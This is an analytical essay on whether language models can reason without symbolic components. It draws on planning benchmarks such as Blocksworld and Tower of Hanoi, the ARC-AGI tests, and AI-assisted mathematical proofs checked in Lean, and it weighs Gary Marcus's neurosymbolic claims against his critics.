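The distinction matters less for long problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. None of the steps are new to the model, but it can now solve problems that it almost never solved before.

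The result also depends on the training. Yue and colleagues describe it as a limit of current methods, and most of their mathematical models were trained only on school and competition problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that orders problems by difficulty. This is plausible because a model can learn from a hard problem only if it sometimes solves it, and training on easier problems first could make that possible.

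### Blocks with disguised names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested language models on planning since 2022. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) published 600 problems from Blocksworld, an old test for planning programs, in *PlanBench*. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time and can only move a block that has nothing on top of it. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan takes four actions: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 also took red off blue first, which was unnecessary but allowed, so its plan counted as correct.

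GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of the problems, and an earlier version of GPT-3 solved 7 per cent. A related study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), found that models of GPT-3's generation produced working plans about 3 per cent of the time and that people did far better.

The group also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. The prompt still states all the rules, so the problems are logically the same. This directly tests variable binding. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview within a week of its release. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without a worked example by o1-preview, earlier models and Fast Downward, a conventional planning program.

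| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 63 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 57 | 19 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 |
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 |

The older models evidently relied on what the words meant. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. o1-preview was the first to do well without familiar words, and it still solved 37 per cent when random strings replaced the names. Luck can't explain correct plans of up to sixteen steps, so o1-preview must often have applied the stated rules to meaningless names. But it did not apply them reliably, since it lost nearly half its score.

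o1-preview also did badly on longer problems. On 110 with six to twenty blocks and ordinary names, it solved 24 per cent. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small problems impossible, it said so in 27 cases and gave a full plan, necessarily wrong, in 54.

### Letting a program check the plans

Before o1 appeared, Kambhampati had concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, because some questions take longer to answer than others. They also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers to a colouring puzzle, its results got worse because it rejected some correct answers.

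They propose this loop instead:

1. The language model suggests a plan.
2. Conventional programs check whether every action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.
3. If the plan fails, a controller puts the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

With up to fifteen rounds, this raised accuracy to 82 per cent on Blocksworld and 70 per cent on a set of delivery problems. Accuracy reached only about 10 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely suggested a plan worth correcting. Any plan the checker accepts is valid, but the model may never suggest a valid one.

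The argument about time applies to single tokens, and a model can write more of them for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that training on worked steps changes the task. They also say that plans approved by a checker would make good training data, which is similar to how reasoning models learn. But a reasoning model has no checker when someone uses it, so its plans aren't guaranteed to be correct. It is also slow and expensive. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

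### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included several of the people behind the altered school problems published the best-known study of such failures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
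- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving any backwards.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote far less. On harder ones, the reasoning models pulled ahead, even when both kinds could use the same number of tokens. Beyond some size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, all of them scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left.

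Given enough attempts, the ordinary models caught up with the reasoning models on a standard set of mathematics problems, but not on puzzles of medium difficulty. This is relevant to Yue and colleagues' result because it raises the possibility that reinforcement learning helps more on unfamiliar problems than on well-known ones.

Tower of Hanoi became the most famous of the four. To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs onto it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

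M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take seven moves. The small disc goes to the third peg, the middle one to the second, and the small one on top of the middle one. The large disc then goes to the third peg, the small one to the first, the middle one to the third, and the small one on top of the middle one. Five discs take 31 moves, seven take 127, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

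Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, a little under 80 per cent of the time, but it almost never solved the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255. With twice as many moves, a model with a sound method and the same small chance of error at each move should have succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Something other than the number of chances for error must have changed.

The number of moves required also doesn't explain why models do better on some puzzles than others. Claude made up to 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only eleven crossings, it usually failed by about the fourth or fifth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing beyond the smallest size. They also tried putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model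 only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Marcus welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* as new support for his old complaint that networks generalise poorly. He noted that a computer solved the puzzle in 1957 and that first-year students routinely write programs that solve it. He conceded that many people fail with eight discs but, as in his reply to Alexander, rejected human weaknesses as the standard. He said that a general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. This is a good reason to want a hybrid, but it doesn't show that the models cannot reason, because by the same test people who lose track of eight discs could not reason either.

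The most widely shared reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections:

- A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a tower of about twelve discs. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.
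- Several models did very well with fifteen discs when the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now use fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. They also dropped towers of more than twelve discs, but the token limit cannot explain failures at eight. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early even though they had tokens left. That would explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

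The programs are harder to assess because Lawsen ran few trials and a model could have memorised the Tower of Hanoi program, which appears in many textbooks. If the model did understand the method, it had a general rule but misapplied it when it had to keep track of the discs itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference allows for that. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure, much as software would in an exam on integration. So the two sides were partly measuring different things, since Lawsen tested whether a model could find or state a method, while Shojaee and colleagues tested whether it could carry one out by hand.

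In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus later dismissed the replies as weak and Lawsen's as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. An early version of Lawsen's reply did overestimate how quickly the token count grows. But including impossible puzzles was a mistake, regardless of who pointed it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached. The model still failed at about eight discs. Two copies working in turns started to fail at four, and often moved discs back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

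Results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because it can be solved by repeatedly taking two pairs over and bringing one back, which never separates anyone from their agent. No such routine works with five pairs and three seats, so the solver has to search for one of very few solutions. Gemini could therefore repeat a rule about a hundred times without a mistake, but it did badly when it had to search a tightly constrained space. GPT-3 had the same weakness in the invented worlds of 2022.

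### A robot with three blocks

In February 2026, Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared a neurosymbolic system, a hybrid with a symbolic planner, with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. By Marcus's account, the task was a version of Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best network 34 per cent. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

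Marcus sees this result as a vindication of Apple's paper. The result is good evidence that a planner saves energy and can handle a larger puzzle when the task suits it. It provides little evidence about reasoning models, because vision-language-action models are a different kind of system, trained to control robots. Marcus also acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose, so the result shows what symbols can do once an engineer has chosen the right ones.

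### The next generation of planners

Later results have superseded the planning results of 2024. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from a planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, while the original 600 had at most five. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

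| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes on a grid. That could have helped it in four of the domains, but it never recognised the puzzle in the other four and lost only seven problems there in total. It also wrote much more when the names were random, so it seems to have made up for the missing meanings with more steps.

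Formal symbolic methods still help some models, though not all need them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a method based on PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, on four of the older problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much better with the method and reached 100 per cent on three of the four sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without it.

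Smaller models may have a more persistent weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions about parts of planning, and found two separate abilities. The first, working out which actions are possible and what they change, improved with model size and with written steps. The second, working out which situations can ever be reached or which must occur on the way to a goal, hardly improved. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Giving the models files to record their search rarely helped. It is unclear whether this holds for models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

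### From 3 per cent to 96

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly such results can change. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 to measure how well a system solves problems unlike any it has seen. As Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, but all the rules use simple ideas such as movement and counting. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) often combines several rules in one task and leaves out tasks that a program can solve by brute force.

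In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The last 30 points came from the software around the network, so the result also depends on whether that software counts as part of the system.

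Case and Danger built AlexNot (2026) to test how well a system could do without a neural network. It represents each candidate rule as a short program and ranks programs by how compactly they describe the examples. It starts with simple programs, then changes and combines the better ones, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost a few thousandths of a cent. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard.

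So a purely symbolic program can solve some problems without being given their rules, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. It scored more than four times as high as o3 had, though on a different selection of tasks. But within about a year and a half, a general-purpose model far outperformed both. Case and Danger take the combined score as evidence that the two approaches complement each other, which is true of systems small enough for the contest's hardware. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

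### What does a collapse show if the next model solves the task?

DeepSeek-R1 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for 255 moves, and the success of later models doesn't change that. But the Apple paper also suggests that current approaches may be "encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". GPT-5, a later model of the same general kind, found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, which is evidence against such a barrier.

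A later success can also mislead, because companies can train models on a puzzle once it is famous. A model may then solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs and be no better at anything else. Results on the 360 new planning problems are therefore better evidence of progress than solving a Tower of Hanoi with more discs would be.

Failure on large enough puzzles also doesn't distinguish reasoners from pattern matchers. The planner Scorpion Maidu follows explicit rules exactly, yet it left 126 of the 360 problems unsolved within its limits of 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory, and nobody concludes from this that it only matches patterns. A wrong move is better evidence of a faulty method than an unsolved puzzle is. A sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a plan with wrong moves in it.

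Any system with limited memory will eventually fail if a critic keeps adding discs. Changing the names is a fairer test because the solution stays the same length. In 2024, o1-preview lost 46 per cent of its score when misleading words replaced the familiar ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 per cent when the replacements were random strings, on much harder problems.

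## Do AI proofs of open problems show that networks can reason without symbolic parts?

AI has solved many open mathematical problems since May 2026. A company can train a model on a famous puzzle, but the models cannot have recalled the solutions to these problems, because nobody had written them yet. It is harder to tell how much the networks did by themselves, because people guided some of the proofs and conventional programs helped with others. A comparison is easier at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. Google DeepMind tackled its problems in 2024 with systems that worked in formal languages, and in 2025 with one that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

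### Searching for proofs in Lean

AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's two systems in 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean's mathematical library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r.

1. The prover unpacks the assumptions, which gives a = r + r and b = s + s.
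2. It now has to name a number t for which a + b = t + t, and it proposes r + s.
3. Lean changes the goal to r + r + s + s = (r + s) + (r + s), and a routine for simple algebra proves it.

The network chooses r + s. If the prover had proposed r × s instead, the routine would have failed and the prover could have tried something else.

This feedback can save a great deal of work. If a proof takes twenty steps and a network gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. If it were told after each step whether it was right, it would need about forty attempts at single steps. Lean helps less than this because it rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that don't advance the proof, which is where GPT-3 went wrong in the invented worlds of 2022.

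Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof's training. A version of Gemini, the company's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Another network searched for a proof or disproof of each one, using the learning method of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess and Go. Whenever Lean verified a proof, training reinforced its steps, so the network could go on to harder problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

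At the 2024 Olympiad, people first translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problems that it generated. AlphaGeometry 2, a successor to the geometry system described earlier, solved a fourth problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

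### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
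| Formal tools | Lean and a geometry engine | None; natural language throughout | None |
| Time | From under a minute to three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Graders | Two mathematicians, both former gold medallists | The Olympiad's own coordinators | Three former medallists |

Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that the company's model had no tools or internet access. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the team trained it with general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, not with formal verification tools. It therefore seems that Lean was not used in either the exam or the training.

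DeepMind's model had more help preparing. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that they gave it good solutions to other problems and general tips on the Olympiad. It also explored several approaches in parallel and combined them. This is closer to coaching a contestant than to building a hybrid with a logic engine.

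The score can make progress look greater than it was. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that models often write several solutions and submit the best, which a student cannot do. Neither objection does much to show that a network needs Lean. The network still wrote every attempt itself and had to recognise the best one without a formal checker.

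Marcus and Ernest Davis called the results "awfully impressive" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), but complained that neither company had explained how its system worked. OpenAI's model had solved a geometry problem by turning it into more than 300 lines of algebra, and it wrote in the style of an informal talk, with muttered reassurances. Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that it was not a standard language model. They also dismissed a prediction that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. By their count, the only theorem of even middling importance that AI had proved by itself was the Robbins conjecture, which a purely symbolic program proved in 1996.

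### Three uses of Lean

People often say that an AI proof "used Lean", but this can mean several things with different implications for the dispute:

- **As a check on a finished proof.** This makes us surer that the proof is correct, but contributes nothing to finding it. A mathematician who has a proof checked in Lean did no less of the reasoning.
- **As feedback during the search.** The program then belongs to the method, because it eliminates bad steps that the network would otherwise have built on. AlphaProof used Lean this way in the contest.
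- **As a source of rewards in training.** The finished network may work without Lean, as a student may work without the teacher who marked the exercises. AlphaProof's training also used Lean for this.

A result from August 2026 illustrates the first use. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and a third employee wrote a version in Lean, which passed the standard validation tool. Nothing in this account suggests that Lean helped with the discovery.

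The system that solves the problem is a hybrid in a demanding sense only if Lean gives it feedback during the search. If Lean supplied only the rewards during training, Marcus can fairly say that the network did not learn from data alone, but the finished network could still be reasoning with only its weights and the text it generates.

### A counterexample to Erdős

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs, or a little under two per point. Other arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, the maximum stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. A disproof needs a fixed ε and larger and larger sets of points that exceed this limit.

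An unreleased OpenAI model solved an open math problem in May 2026. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that the model reasoned at great length in writing. Mathematicians then found the counterexample in the transcript and rewrote the important parts as a shorter proof. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the result.

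People therefore contributed mostly by choosing the problem and by tidying up and checking the answer. Newport thinks the real technical news is that chain-of-thought reasoning found the answer without the intricate software that earlier AI mathematics relied on. Of the 2026 results discussed here, this is the best evidence that a network can do research-level reasoning without a symbolic engine.

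It is less clear how original the reasoning was. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, said that most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it. The model instead looked for a counterexample and kept extending known techniques with what Bloom called "superhuman levels of patience". One could call this matching patterns from the literature only in the strongest sense, that of applying abstract methods to new material, and a mathematician who did the same would get credit for reasoning.

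Marcus objected that OpenAI had not said how many prompts it tried or how many failed, so the success rate was unknown.

### The 722 manuscripts

In its next large release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. This is a very high success rate for problems that people had not solved, even though it would be low for an exam.

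People picked the problems and wrote the prompts, which is a much smaller contribution than they make to most joint work. Lean's contribution is harder to determine. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45 per cent. Lean served at least as a check for those papers, but the rest may have no formal proof, so it is unlikely that every result depended on finding one.

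The Lean check was useful. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that a sign error caused the withdrawals. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The three withdrawals alone would be weak statistical evidence, because even if errors had nothing to do with whether a paper had Lean code, there would be about a one-in-six chance that all three fell among the 55 per cent without it. But there is also a direct reason to trust the code, which is that Lean rejects a proof if a sign error makes a step invalid.

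Some of the October results apparently required more than persistence with known methods. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) cites the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This proof also came with a Lean version, so we can't tell from the proof alone whether the model used Lean's feedback to find the construction.

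### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Aaronson's simple version, the number of primes up to n is close to what we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), and the error is never much larger than √n, however large n is. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of 129 is well under √n, which is 1,000.

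On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and gave the true length as about 60,000 pages.

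The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its library, mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that their checks matched four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier. The questions were whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. The last question matters because, as Aaronson notes, past bugs have let people prove that 0 = 1.

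Humans and Lean both contributed much more here than in May. Marcus thinks that current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge's months of guidance. He also stresses that the work relied heavily on Lean and on mathlib, a library of two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. He does not say whether Lean helped to find the ideas or only to formalize them. Nobody could plausibly write 17.4 million lines that compile without running Lean repeatedly, so it must at least have given feedback during the formalization.

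The most famous of these proofs is therefore weak evidence that networks can reason without symbolic parts. It is much better evidence of what a person, a network and a proof assistant can do together, and Marcus can fairly cite it for that.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus had argued since July 2025 that the leading companies were quietly adopting his approach. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) points out that models such as OpenAI's o3 can write a Python program and have an interpreter run it. He quotes François Chollet, who calls such a combination "obviously" neurosymbolic. In 2018, Hinton told an audience that recent progress came from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that companies have now put a program inside, and that it works.

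His everyday example is a crossword. Without running code, ChatGPT produced a five-by-five grid and listed 4 down as "REACT", although the letters in the grid spelled "RCRCT". When o3 used code, it built correct grids faster than he could.

His main evidence was the performance of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in more than a hundred fields. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that it scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent with them. A version that ran several agents at once scored 44.4 per cent.

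Tools do improve results, but not all of the gain comes from symbol manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) lists web search as well as Python among the tools, and looking up a fact is different from computing an answer. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects that xAI allowed Python in two mathematics contests that people are meant to do by hand, which made the comparison unfair.

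Networks without tools were also improving quickly. The best score in the first paper on the exam, from January 2025, was 8 per cent. Grok 4 improved on that score by more without tools than it then gained by using them. Without tools, it also narrowly beat o3 with tools, which scored 24.9 per cent. These figures suggest that training and tools both matter, but Marcus took the same results as a sign that scaling was running out.

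Marcus made a stronger claim in April 2026, after the source code leaked for Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, in which ordinary if-then rules determine what happens next. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Counting branches cannot support this conclusion, because nearly all conventional software is full of if-then rules, including the software behind chatbots that Marcus considers pure networks. Measuring how much the rules contribute would require running the same model with and without them. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with adapted software, which suggests that the rules can contribute a lot, although the same software would have achieved nothing with GPT-2.

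### What the critics replied

Many readers thought Marcus had redefined his position. In an online discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that if a Python interpreter counts, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022, and that the essay "looks like a surrender". This is partly unfair, because Marcus had called deep learning one tool among many in 2018, and he wrote in his 2025 essay that just adding an interpreter to a language model is unlikely to be enough for general intelligence. But in 2022 he argued that the models could not reason, and the success of a model that decides for itself when to write a program does not support that claim.

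The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen has objected that connectionists themselves foresaw networks that use external symbols. In 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton discussed how people multiply three-digit numbers. Few can do it in their heads, but anyone who has learned the method can write the numbers down, recognise a familiar small problem such as 2 × 3, write the result in the right place and look at the page again. In this account, a pattern matcher can do long multiplication by using symbols written on paper.

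A network that writes Python and reads the result fits this description about as well as it fits Marcus's. Hinton was one of the four authors, so his later scorn for hybrids was presumably aimed at symbols inside the system, not at any use of symbols. Both camps expected symbolic tools to help, so the tools' success cannot show which camp is right.

Aaronson replies in the title of his post on the Riemann hypothesis, which ironically uses "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for the idea that language models string together likely words without understanding them. His irony works against the view that the models only repeat their training text, but not against Marcus's claim about symbolic parts, because the model had access to Lean, a symbolic proof checker. Aaronson also expects mathematicians to remain dissatisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks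 will take years.

### Three definitions of "neurosymbolic"

Much of the argument depends on how broadly people define "neurosymbolic". Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church". Google DeepMind's announcement describes AlphaGeometry 2 as a neuro-symbolic hybrid but does not use the term for AlphaProof, which Marcus counts as neurosymbolic. The table gives a strict, a middle and a broad definition, and what we should expect under each if reasoning requires a neurosymbolic system.

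| Definition | What counts | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Engineers build in a component that carries out steps of the reasoning by explicit rules, as in AlphaGeometry | Systems without such a component fail at long, exact arguments |
| Middle | The network may also call a general symbolic tool while it works, such as Python or Lean | Networks without tools fail at such arguments, and the same networks do much better with tools |
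| Broad | Symbols play any part, including in training, in the surrounding software or in what the network writes | Almost any result |

The evidence goes against the strict claim. The two gold-medal models of 2025 wrote long, exact arguments in ordinary language without a deduction engine. The strict definition is also the one that fits the best-known objections. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But xAI used reinforcement learning to train Grok 4 to use its tools, so people did not craft this skill by hand.

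Under the middle definition, the evidence supports the claim that symbolic tools make systems more capable and reliable, but not the claim that reasoning is impossible without them. Tools raise scores, sometimes by a lot, and AlphaProof and the Riemann proof are clear successes for hybrids. But the Olympiad results show that networks can also reason well without tools, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture apparently shows that they can do so in research too.

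Under the broad definition, none of these results count against Marcus, because even OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote algebra, which is symbolic. But if he wants credit for predicting the success of Claude Code, he needs a definition under which some successful system would have proved him wrong.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Marcus also argues, without relying on definitions, that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. In mathematics, a program can check a proof, so a company can generate endless training problems and reward the right answers. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean or mathlib. Commenting on the October release, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". After the Riemann proof, he compared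 it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess.

The comparison with Deep Blue seems too harsh. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems are language models or close relatives of them, and models in Astra's family also won NetHack and learned the rules of unfamiliar games. Those tasks also have clear outcomes, but they have no library like mathlib. Lean cannot fully explain the success in mathematics if OpenAI trained its 2025 model on tasks that are hard to verify. xAI also says that it extended Grok 4's training from mathematics and programming to checkable questions in many other fields, so the range of questions that companies can check is growing.

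Still, none of this shows that the skill carries over to subjects where experts disagree about what a correct answer looks like. Newport suspects that the companies concentrate on mathematics and programming because these suit language models. If a model were more generally brilliant, he argues, the company would show it solving problems that earn money. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company would advertise its model's mathematics even if the model were equally good at law. A proof, unlike a client's contract, is easy to publish and easy for outsiders to judge.

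The objection also does not count against the claim that the models reason in mathematics. A chess grandmaster may reason badly about politics and still reason well about chess. Rothschild's version of the problem-solving standard requires good inferences across many domains, so narrow success meets it only in part. By the procedural standard, a method that worked only where Lean had supplied the rewards would look more like a collection of specialised skills than a general capacity to reason.

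The practical difficulty is sorting good answers from bad ones. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and publish what it achieved on 372 because a referee or a program can tell a proof from a failed attempt. A hospital could not sort 4,000 diagnoses this way if only 9 per cent of them were useful. Outside mathematics, much therefore depends on whether a model can detect its own failures. OpenAI's Olympiad model did so once in 2025, when it stated that it could not solve the sixth problem, but one example is weak evidence that models can do this reliably.
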